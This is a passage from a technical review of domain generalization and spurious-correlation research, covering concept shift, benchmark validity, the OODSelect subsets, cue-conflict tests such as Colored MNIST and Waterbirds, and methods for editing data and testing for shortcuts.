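Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the supposedly causal features didn't behave as the theory requires. They examined concept shift, a change between domains in how the target depends on the features, in three datasets where causal predictors trailed furthest. In the income task, place of birth and race showed a lot of concept shift, although Nastl and Hardt had classed both as causal. So did age and difficulty with memory or vision in a task about public health insurance. Many non-causal features showed hardly any. Either the classification was wrong or unmeasured variables confounded the relationships, and in both cases we would expect a predictor that can use the stable non-causal features to perform better.

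Machlanski and colleagues illustrate the point with synthetic data:

y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise.

Here x is the causal feature, r is a vector of non-causal features, and s controls the shift. Linear regressions trained on all the features with s = 1 predicted better than those trained on x alone when tested with s = 1, but worse when tested with s = −1.

The errors are easy to work out if the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and b has length 1. With enough data, the full model learns the coefficients a and b, and the causal model learns only a. In a domain with shift s, the full model's error is (s − 1)bᵀr plus noise, so its mean squared error is 1 + (1 − s)². The causal model's error is s·bᵀr plus noise, so its mean squared error is 1 + s².

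| s in the test domain | All features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The causal model does better once s falls below one half, so the non-causal relation must lose more than half its strength but doesn't have to reverse.

In this experiment, x and r differ in their stability. Since r appears in the equation that generates y, a structural reading would make r a cause of y whose effect changes between domains. The simulation therefore supports the uncontroversial claim that stable features transfer better than unstable ones, but it doesn't show that causal features are the stable ones.

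Machlanski and colleagues also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether features were stable before calling them causal. But keeping only features that were stable across all domains, including the test domain, would almost guarantee good transfer, so the experiment would no longer test whether causal knowledge helps. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but argue that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. The evidence of concept shift supports their argument.

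### Hidden confounders

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the unstable causal features, based on a hidden variable U whose distribution differs between domains. If U affects only the features and the features cause the target, P(Y | X) stays the same across domains. If U affects only the target and the target causes the features, P(X | Y) stays the same. If U affects both, both conditional distributions can change. P(X, Y | U) is still the same in every domain, but it can't be estimated because U is hidden.

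A correct causal effect can predict badly, as a numerical example shows. Let y = x − 2u, and suppose three training domains have u = 0, 5 and 10. In each domain, x = u + v, where v varies a little from case to case. Within a domain, y rises by 1 when x rises by 1. But the domain averages of (x, y) are (0, 0), (5, −5) and (10, −10), so a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards, close to y = −x. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when groups are combined.

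In a new domain with u = 20, the truth is y = −20 + v. The pooled line predicts about −20 − v, which has the wrong slope but is nearly right on average. A predictor with the correct slope of 1 and the average training intercept of −10 predicts 10 + v, which is 30 too high. Subtracting twice the domain's average x from x predicts y exactly, because that average equals u. In a similar simulation by Reddy and colleagues, both ordinary regression and IRM learned a slope with the wrong sign, and adding summary statistics of each domain corrected it.

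Their general analysis uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let R = φ(X) be the representation, Ŷ the prediction computed from it, and E the domain. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(R; Y | E) + ½[I(R; E) − I(R; E | Y)] + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | R)] − I(R; Y | Ŷ).

The terms have these meanings:

- I(R; Y | E), conditional informativeness, is what the representation reveals about the label within a domain.
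- I(R; E), feature shift, is how much the representation differs between domains, and I(R; E | Y), variation, is how much it differs among inputs with the same label.
- I(Y; E), label shift, is how much the labels differ between domains, and I(Y; E | R), concept shift, is how much they still differ once the representation is known.
- I(R; Y | Ŷ), the residual, is information about the label that the final predictor fails to use.

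The formula follows from two facts. First, Ŷ is computed from R, so it contains all of R's information about the label except the residual. Second, each square bracket equals I(R; Y) − I(R; Y | E), which is R's information about the label in the pooled data minus its information about the label within domains. The formula averages the two brackets, so it holds for any causal graph.

IRM is designed to eliminate concept shift. It can do this by discarding information, which can also lower conditional informativeness. *When Shifts Happen*, the slides for the 2026 conference version, argues that if U affects both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X, the bracketed terms cancel, leaving only conditional informativeness minus the residual. On this view, a method should learn as much as it can within each domain.

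But the cancellation can't hold in every case. Suppose half the photographs come from a site with only coyotes in front of rocks, and half from a site with only dogs in front of grass. The site affects the species and the photograph, and the species affects the photograph, so the graph has the required form. Yet the background carries one bit of information about the species in the pooled data and none within either site, so the simpler result must need further conditions. Even the general formula covers only the domains over which E ranges, so it provides no guarantee for any other domain.

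The slides also give accuracies for Nastl and Hardt's feature sets. XGB is a tree ensemble, and MLP is an ordinary neural network. GDRO minimises error on the worst-performing group, and VREX penalises differences in error between domains.

| Method | In domain, causal | In domain, all | New domain, causal | New domain, arguably causal | New domain, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGB | 81.24% | 85.22% | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
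| MLP | 80.51% | 83.64% | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |
| GDRO | 80.92% | 78.40% | 69.61% | 73.49% | 72.28% |
| IRM | 67.91% | 71.17% | 61.21% | 62.96% | 64.89% |
| VREX | 54.39% | 59.74% | 56.62% | 63.53% | 63.06% |

Every method is more accurate in new domains with all features than with causal features alone. Most of the gain comes from the arguably causal features, and three of the five methods lose a little accuracy when the other features are added. The theory allows for these results because extra features informative about the hidden confounder raise conditional informativeness and reduce concept shift, but also increase variation, which hurts the predictor.

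IRM's low scores are weaker evidence against invariance. It trails the MLP by more than 12 points even in the training domains. Nastl and Hardt, who tuned IRM themselves, found it roughly level with standard models trained on causal features. Poor optimisation or tuning could account for much of the difference. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that standard evaluations do not separate the possible reasons for such failures, and proposed splitting the error into components.

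The table also shows that a small drop in accuracy is poor evidence of causal features, since a predictor that has learned little can't lose much accuracy in a new domain. With all features, IRM's accuracy drops 6.3 points from the training domains to the new ones and XGB's drops 8.2, but XGB is still 12 points more accurate in the new domains. VREX scores higher in the new domains than in the training ones.

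### Which shifts are a valid test?

The synthetic equation showed that the best performer can depend entirely on how the test domain differs from the training domains. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of difference. In a diversity shift, the new domain contains unfamiliar kinds of input, such as sketches after training on photographs. In a correlation shift, familiar features have a new relation to the label. Only a correlation shift directly tests reliance on spurious features, but most earlier work used datasets dominated by diversity shift.

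There is a quick way to suspect that a benchmark lacks a harmful correlation shift. In 2021, Miller and colleagues described a pattern called accuracy on the line: across many models, those with higher accuracy in the training domains also have higher accuracy in the new one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, restate the definition as

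|Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) − a·Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(f))| ≤ ε for every model f,

where acc_ID and acc_OOD are in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The function Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the scale of a standard Gaussian, so that 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. If one model scores 84% in distribution and 69% out of distribution, and another scores 98% and 84%, both lie on the line with a = 2. A small ε means that all the models lie close to one line.

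Many researchers took this pattern as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) concludes instead that the benchmarks lack the shifts they are supposed to test. It derives conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. The central condition is that, out of distribution, the spurious correlation either reverses or becomes sufficiently weak compared with the noise, as described in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by three of the same researchers.

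To see what "sufficiently" means, let y be 1 for a coyote and −1 for a dog, and make both cues continuous:

coat C = y + noise, background B = 2ry + t·noise.

The noise terms are independent standard Gaussians, and r = t = 1 in training, so the best classifier in training predicts the label from the sign of C + 2B. Its accuracy in a new domain is Φ((1 + 4r)/√(1 + 4t²)), while a classifier that uses only the coat has accuracy Φ(1) = 84% in every domain.

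| Domain | Coat only | Both cues |
|---|---|---|
| Training (r = 1, t = 1) | 84% | 99% |
| Background half as strong (r = 0.5) | 84% | 91% |
| Background a quarter as strong (r = 0.25) | 84% | 81% |
| Background uninformative (r = 0) | 84% | 67% |
| Background reversed (r = −1) | 84% | 9% |
| Background noise tripled (t = 3) | 84% | 79% |

The classifier that relies on the background remains more accurate until r falls below about 0.31 or the noise is about 2.45 times as large as in training. Beyond either threshold, giving the background more weight raises accuracy in training but lowers it in the new domain, so the two accuracies no longer rise together.

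Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays that learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. If a second hospital's X-rays are also taken after treatment, the tube will predict the condition there too, and the model will appear to generalise. A valid test would use X-rays taken before treatment. These would show no tube, so the model could miss the patients who still need a diagnosis.

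Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, another widely used collection of benchmarks. Most showed accuracy on the line, which by the researchers' criterion makes them misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. The researchers list the few that pass and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. A pandemic can change which patients hospitals X-ray and how they treat them without changing what a diseased lung looks like.

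The criterion works better for rejecting benchmarks than for approving them. If every valid shift breaks the line, a benchmark with accuracy on the line is not valid. But the line can break for other reasons, such as when the images are so difficult that all models are guessing. Researchers still need a reason to think that a particular spurious relation changed, and a valid shift in the background does not show whether a model relies on the light.

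A predictor that adapts to the new domain can also pass a valid test while using the spurious feature. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proposes using predictions from stable features to help use unstable ones. Suppose the background in the two-cue example is now right only 10% of the time. Without labels, an algorithm can observe that the coat indicates a coyote in 26% of the photographs with rocks. Since the coat is right 80% of the time, the true share of coyotes in those photographs, p, satisfies 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.26, so p = 10%. The algorithm can then reverse its use of the background and score 90%, as a retrained predictor would. A test of whether a predictor relies on the spurious feature should therefore keep the predictor fixed.

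### Subsets that reverse the trend

A benchmark with accuracy on the line may still contain many images on which spurious features do harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues built a method called OODSelect to look for them:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training domains, and measure their in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which images from the new domain each model classifies correctly.
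3. Search for a subset of S images on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their in-distribution accuracy.

Trying every subset is impossible, so the method gives each image a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD on the weighted images) + λ(S − Σ s_j)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to S.

The most striking result came from models that judged whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormal finding. The models trained on four datasets and were tested on a fifth. Across models, the correlation between in- and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 on all 71,433 test images. On a selected subset of 55,000 images, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.60. Their detailed results list −0.46 for a subset of the same size, with a standard error of 0.14, so the sign is more certain than the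 exact value.

For each dataset, the next table gives the largest subset found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. All values come from the detailed results.

| New domain | Pearson, all images or comments | Size of subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
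| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects in scenes (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues conclude from the Spearman (rank) correlations that outliers do not drive their results. This holds for the chest X-rays, their example, and for the comments. But for hospital 5 and the sketches, the rank correlation at these sizes is positive, so the negative Pearson value probably depends on a minority of models with extreme accuracies.

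### Was the subset simply searched for?

A search over tens of thousands of images will find a negative correlation whether or not it means anything. If all 1,080 models in the search answered the chest X-ray task by flipping coins, each image's results would still correlate with in-distribution accuracy by chance, typically by about 0.03 in either direction. If somebody then picked the half of the images with negative values, these tiny correlations would add up while the noise averaged out, and accuracy on the chosen images would have a correlation of about −0.98 with in-distribution accuracy.

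The same subset would have an expected correlation of zero on models not used in the search. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore used 60% of their models to select images, 20% to choose the settings and the remaining 20% to compute the reported correlations. Coin flips would rarely produce −0.46 or −0.60 on the last group. Because the models might still resemble one another, the researchers also repeated the test using different architecture families for selection and evaluation. The strength of the correlation changed, but the conclusion did not.

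Unstable correlations in smaller samples don't explain the result, because random subsets of 55,000 chest X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, almost the same as the full set. Difficulty alone doesn't explain it either. With 10,000 images, the correlation was −0.99 for images chosen by OODSelect, −0.37 for the images that models most often got wrong, and 0.84 for random images.

These controls show that the subset has a property that extends to new models, but not that it extends to new images, because the search and the final evaluation used the same images. To show that, researchers would need a description of the subset that they could apply to fresh data. In the camera-trap data, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while the excluded ones include centred bobcats in daylight. Among the chest X-rays, a category of disease of the lung lining was somewhat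 more common in the subset than in the full set (68% against 61%). The researchers also used AI models to generate descriptions, but the results were inconsistent.

It is also unclear how much harm the negative correlation represents, because a correlation can be strong even when the line's slope is shallow. Suppose a better model loses 1 point on the selected 77% of the chest X-rays and gains 10 points on the other 23%. It gains about 1.5 points overall, so most people would still prefer it.

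The correlation also doesn't identify the cause. Wrong labels could produce it, since more accurate models would disagree with them more often. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue against this explanation because the most misclassified images usually have a correlation near zero. That is weak evidence, because if nearly every model gets an image wrong, the results on it vary too little to correlate much with anything. Vision-language models, which classify images from written descriptions without training on the task, provide better evidence. Their accuracy on the selected chest X-rays had a correlation of 0.94 with their in-distribution accuracy. If wrong labels were the main cause, better vision-language models should have done worse on these X-rays too. The researchers treat this result cautiously, because the models may have seen all or none of the public datasets in training.

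A causal method could score well on such a subset merely because it trains badly, since the search chose images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. A fair test compares the method with ordinary models that have the same in-distribution accuracy. If they all score 80% in distribution and the causal method does better on the subset, that is some evidence that it relies less on the features that hurt the others.

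## What happens when the causal and the spurious cue disagree?

A spurious cue may be almost as reliable in a new domain as it was in training. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a classifier on inputs where the core and spurious cues point to different labels, so that its answer shows which cue it followed.

The simplest test uses a two-by-two design. Suppose each photograph shows a coyote or a dog, in front of rocks or grass. The classifier trains on two of the four combinations, for example coyotes with rocks and dogs with grass, so the animal and the background always agree. Researchers then test it on the other two.

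| | Rocks | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Coyote | Training | Test |
| Dog | Test | Training |

A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background both score 100% on the training combinations, so nothing in the training data favours the animal. On the test combinations, the first scores 100% and the second scores 0%. The test shows which cue a classifier uses, but the researchers have to decide which one it should have used.

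Studies that test conflicting cues should report accuracy separately for the two test cells. A classifier that always predicts "coyote" scores 100% in one cell and 0% in the other. Its average is 50%, the same as a classifier that follows each cue half the time.

Testing without the spurious cue also helps. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) added a short line to 30% of the training images, red for one class and blue for the other. In its three test sets, the line matched the image's class, matched the opposite class, or was absent. A classifier that fails on the second set may never have learned the core feature, or may have learned it but given the line more weight. It will do well on images without a line only if it learned the core feature.

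### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced Colored MNIST in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They constructed each example in three steps:

1. Give a handwritten digit the label 0 if it is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip the label with probability 25%.
3. Colour the digit red or green to match the final label, but use the wrong colour in 20% of images in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain.

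The digit's shape indicates the right label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour indicates the right label 85% of the time on average in training and 10% in the test domain.

| Classifier | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (ideal) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only (ideal) | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

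The ordinary network's score of 17.1% gives a rough measure of how much it relied on colour. Shape and colour indicate different labels in 70% of the test images. If the network gives the shared answer whenever the cues agree, and follows shape in a fraction q of the conflicts, its accuracy is 0.10 + 0.65q. A score of 17.1% then means that it followed shape in about 11% of the conflicts. Its training accuracy is higher than colour alone allows, so it probably also memorised some of the flipped labels.

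IRM's test score is good evidence that its predictor relied mostly on shape. But DomainBed showed that IRM's advantage disappears when researchers choose the final model without test data.

The result also depends on which cue is stable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a flipped version in which colour is the stable cue and shape the unstable one. The two versions are the same problem when reduced to two binary cues and a label, but networks process colour and shape differently, and IRM's failures were more evident when colour was the stable cue. Swapping the roles of the cues therefore helps check whether a method finds stable features or merely favours one kind of feature.

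### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds gives a separate score for each combination of bird type and background, whereas Colored MNIST gives one score for the whole test domain. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) created the dataset by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

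Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Average accuracy can be high even when a classifier fails on one group, because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so getting all of them wrong would lower the average by only 1.2 points.

The table compares ERM with group DRO (GDRO), which needs to know the background of every training image to identify the worst-performing group.

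| Training method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| ERM, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| ERM, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The method with the lowest average accuracy has the highest worst-group accuracy. With standard settings, ERM classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, so it must have memorised them without learning to ignore the background. Researchers therefore need new images of the rare combinations to test whether a model relies on the background.

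A low worst-group score doesn't always mean that a classifier relied on the spurious cue, because a group can be difficult for other reasons. Comparing accuracy on waterbirds on land with accuracy on waterbirds on water helps separate these explanations, since both groups contain the same type of bird and only the background differs systematically.

Success on one such benchmark may not carry over to another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds retrains only the network's last layer, and it was second worst on NICO++. They argue that a benchmark should make ordinary training fail on some groups, give different methods different scores, and rank methods much as similar benchmarks do. ImageNetBG, a benchmark based on image backgrounds, met none of these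 conditions. An ordinary classifier's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points across the groups in ImageNetBG, compared with 12.65 in Waterbirds. A benchmark can't show that a new method has fixed reliance on a spurious cue if that cue barely hurts ordinary training.

### Predicting which cue a classifier will follow

A 2026 project from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applied the two-by-two design to 37 features of text, ranging from language and tone to whether a passage contained lies. In one case, a classifier learned to separate Spanish passages containing code from English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English passages containing code, it sorted them by language.

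The 37 features form 666 pairs, and 663 of these allowed all four combinations. The author trained on each of the 663 pairs both ways round (for example, also on English code and Spanish prose), which made 1,326 contests. One AI model wrote the passages, and another checked that each had the intended features. The author then compared two kinds of classifier built on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. The first was made by fine-tuning all the model's weights, and the second was a linear probe on its frozen activations, averaged over the passage.

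The outcome of a contest between features A and B is the log-odds that the classifier follows A rather than B, averaged over the two test cells. The author found that one number per feature, its strength s, predicts this well:

outcome(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B.

As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' strengths predicts which one wins. Strengths estimated without a given pair predicted that pair's winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. This shows that the strengths apply to new pairings of familiar features, but not that anyone could predict a new feature's strength before running any contests.

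For probes, there is a simple explanation. Suppose feature A moves the average activation by +a or −a, and B moves it by +b or −b. The two training classes then lie at a + b and −(a + b), so a simple probe scores a passage by its position along the direction a + b. A test passage in which the features conflict lies at a − b, and its score is

(a − b)·(a + b) = |a|² − |b|².

The probe follows whichever feature changes the activations more, regardless of which one its designer considers core. Language was among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. A probe trained to detect lies could therefore easily learn some other property that the false passages share.

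Naming the intended feature in the prompt moved the fine-tuned classifier towards that feature in the large majority of cases, although the classifier relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named. It hardly affected the probes, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced its activations. Adding training examples from one of the two conflict cells produced correct answers in the other cell for 69% of pairs, but failed systematically when the unwanted feature was much stronger.

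Giving each feature a single strength is also a simplification. In a test of mood against confidence, fine-tuned models relied on mood when happy passages were confident, and on confidence when happy passages were hedged. When two features were almost equally strong, the models from about 40% of fine-tuning runs gave nearly every passage the same label, and so used neither feature.

AI tools ran most of the study's experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The study reports around an 80% chance that its overall story is correct, but a better-than-even chance that at least one conclusion is wrong. The rankings for probes were nearly identical in four other language models, so they are probably not a quirk of Qwen3-1.7B. The main worry is the generated passages. If those intended to contain lies also differ in some unintended way, every model could respond to that difference.

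### Editing text

Natural datasets often contain few conflicts between the two cues, so researchers create them by editing examples. In 2020, Kaushik and colleagues asked crowd workers to revise film reviews so that positive ones became negative and vice versa, while changing as little else as possible. The film and its genre stay the same, so a classifier that treats "horror" as a sign of a bad review will tend to give both versions the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

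Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets in the same year. Experts make small edits to a test example that usually change the correct answer, and researchers measure how often a model gets every version right. If a classifier is right on 80% of the originals and 80% of the revisions, and its errors are independent, it will get both right 64% of the time. A classifier that ignores the edited words will never get both right when the correct answers differ.

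These edits change the core feature and try to hold the others fixed. But editors may reuse a few stock changes, such as inserting "not", or make the text less fluent. Researchers can ask new readers to label the revised text without seeing the original. They can also include edits of similar size that leave the label unchanged, to test whether the model responds to meaning or to signs of editing.

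### Editing images

A background swap instead changes the spurious feature and keeps the object. Pasting can leave unnatural edges and mismatched light, so in their work on ImageNet backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues compared objects pasted onto a background from another image of the same class with objects pasted onto a background from a random class. Both kinds of image contain pasting artefacts, so the difference in accuracy between them is better evidence of reliance on the background than a comparison with untouched photographs.

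*ExMap* (2024) removed the backgrounds from the Waterbirds test images. This removes the misleading cue, but a network trained without blank backgrounds might fail because the images are unfamiliar.

Researchers can also remove the object and check whether the classifier still names it. If they paint over a coyote in black, its outline remains visible. A black rectangle hides the outline but shows the animal's approximate size and position. Filling the space with nearby scenery hides more, although shadows or tracks may remain.

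Another common test combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the cues in a widely used set of such images. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, people's answers scored 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people can't recognise the texture, a model's failure to classify by it is weak evidence of which cue the model prefers. The researchers built a new set with separate images for each cue, which raised agreement to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the textures in the older images also contain colour and parts of outlines.

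The usual score for these images is also hard to interpret. It divides the number of answers that match the shape by the number that match either cue. As Kim and colleagues point out, a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

A network that favors texture when texture and shape conflict may not rely on it to the same degree in ordinary images. To measure reliance, researchers can weaken one cue at a time and see how much accuracy falls, but blurring the texture may destroy more information than distorting the shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to correct for this by comparing edits that do equal damage. They compute J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, from a fixed set of simple image measurements,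 and define an edit's damage as 1 − J_edited/J_clean. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests greater reliance on texture. An earlier comparison without this matching had reached the opposite conclusion. The new result depends on whether the simple measurements capture the information networks use.

### Edits by generative models

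Generative models can produce edits in bulk, and researchers often use a second model, called a validator, to reject edits that changed the object. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) defines a false accept as an edit that altered the core feature but passed the validator and kept its old label. Training on false accepts teaches a classifier to rely less on the core feature.

Alavi calculates how many false accepts a simple linear classifier can tolerate. Suppose the core cue is right with probability p, and one spurious cue that the edits never change is right with probability ρ. Training on the edited images produces a classifier that fails when the cues conflict once the share of false accepts reaches

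δ* = (p − ρ)/(2p − 1).

If p = 0.95 and ρ = 0.90, this limit is about 5.6%. If the edits cover every spurious cue, it is 50%.

Someone should therefore audit a random sample of accepted edits. If none of 100 audited edits altered the animal, the 95% upper limit on the false-accept rate is about 3%. Suppose a classifier changes its answer on 12% of accepted edits. With at most 3% false accepts, it changes its answer on 9.3% to 12.4% of the valid ones. These figures could still be misleading if the validator tends to reject valid edits of difficult images, such as those with partly hidden animals.

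Alavi also uses placebo edits. To test reliance on rocks, a researcher would replace them with grass in one edit and with different rocks in another. Any effect that both edits share probably comes from the editing itself.

Making a classifier rely less on one spurious cue can make it worse on some examples where cues conflict, which researchers call the Whac-a-Mole effect. Suppose the coat is right 80% of the time, the background 90% and the hour of the day 80%. Alavi's model weights each cue by its log-odds of being right, which are 1.39, 2.20 and 1.39. For a coyote with a typical coat, at a typical hour, but in front of grass, the total is 1.39 + 1.39 − 2.20 = 0.58, so the classifier is right. If edited training images make the hour uninformative, its weight falls to zero, the total becomes −0.81, and the classifier is wrong. Researchers who tested only this combination would conclude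 that the edits had made the classifier worse, but in this model the worst-group accuracy over all combinations cannot fall.

Generated edits are still less effective than exact ones. Alavi's method improved on ordinary training on five of six benchmarks when it used generated edits, but it did better when it could choose from a library of the benchmarks' own edits.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes a cue

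Some attributes, such as a patient's age in a chest X-ray, are difficult to edit. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) instead varied how much information about age a model's representation contains. They trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and added a second output that predicts age from the same representation. Strengthening the training signal from this output makes the representation encode age more precisely, and reversing the signal removes information about age. They trained 125 models, using five random seeds at each of 25 signal strengths.

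Age is a genuine risk factor for many diseases, so using it is not always a mistake. Brown and colleagues call the use of age a shortcut if it makes a model's error rates differ between age groups without considerably improving performance. They measured how much the error rates changed with age, and correlated this with the error of a separate probe that predicted age. A negative correlation means that models with less information about age tended to be fairer.

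They also made two altered datasets to check the method. In the biased one, they removed many of the conflicting cases (older patients without effusion and younger patients with it). In the balanced one, they roughly matched the ages of patients with and without effusion.

| Training data | Mean age gap, with and without effusion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 |
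| Balanced | Approximately matched | 0.116 (not significant) |

The method thus detected a strong shortcut where the researchers had encouraged one and no shortcut where they had removed the correlation. Measuring only how much age information the models encoded would not have shown this. Among models with similar age-probe errors (8.5 to 9.5 years), performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and 47% after training on biased data.

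The method is less convincing when the correlation is weak. For a skin-disease model that was less likely to detect acne in older patients, the correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut did not seem to be the cause. But this is close to the −0.224 (p = 0.016) that they treated as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. Reversing the age signal could also remove signs of disease that happen to correlate with age. As they note, the test detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its size, and it requires an intervention that changes the encoding over a wide range.

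### Necessary and sufficient features

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, turn the idea of changing one feature into a formal criterion. Let Z be 1 if an image has a feature and Y be 1 if it has a label. Y(Z = 1) is the label the image would have received if the feature had been present. They define:

- Probability of sufficiency: P(Y(Z = 1) = 1 | Z = 0, Y = 0), the chance that adding the feature to an image without the feature or the label would produce the label. This is their measure of non-spuriousness.
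- Probability of necessity: P(Y(Z = 0) = 0 | Z = 1, Y = 1), the chance that removing the feature from an image with both would remove the label. This is their measure of efficiency, which penalises redundant features.
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS): P(Y(Z = 1) = 1 and Y(Z = 0) = 0), the chance that the label would follow the feature both ways.

Adding a dog's face to a picture would usually produce the label "dog", while adding grass would not. Nobody can observe the same image both with and without the feature, so PNS is generally impossible to calculate exactly. But it has a lower bound:

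PNS ≥ P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 0)).

Suppose annotators would label 90% of images "coyote" if every animal had a coyote's coat, and 15% if none did. The coat's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is then at least 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. If changing the background left the share at 50%, the lower bound for the background would be zero. The background could still matter, because a rocky background could change some labels to "coyote" and an equal number to "dog".

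Estimating the bound from ordinary data requires four assumptions:

- Annotators choose the label by looking at the image, and nothing else influences both. If Y is instead the animal's true species, giving a dog a coyote's coat does not change Y, so even the coat has a PNS of zero.
- The hidden common cause C that makes pixels correlated can be computed from the image (pinpointability).
- Every value of the feature remains possible for each value of C (positivity).
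- The pixels that the representation uses can take every combination of values (observability).

Under these assumptions, P(Y | do(Z = z)) is the average of P(Y | Z = z, C) over the distribution of C. The last two assumptions are hard to meet for photographs, because neighbouring pixels constrain one another. Wang and Jordan therefore restrict the calculation to representations that depend on a limited set of pixels. They also use the bound to train representations, and report better out-of-distribution predictions.

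The criterion can't make up for a lack of examples in which the causal and spurious cues disagree. If every coyote in the data stands in front of rocks and every dog in front of grass, no image shows how annotators would label a coyote on grass.

### Cues that nobody thought to vary

All these tests depend on someone suspecting a particular cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) observes that people must know a shortcut exists before they can prevent a model from using it. A team could balance coyotes and dogs across rocks and grass but overlook that one brand of camera took most of the coyote pictures.

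Medical images contain many spurious cues. *ShortKit-ML* describes earlier findings that the model of scanner could strongly predict hip-fracture labels, and that classifiers could rely on rulers and left-right markers. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) examines camera traces that vision encoders can detect but people can't see. It also discusses earlier evidence that networks use frequency patterns in images as shortcuts.

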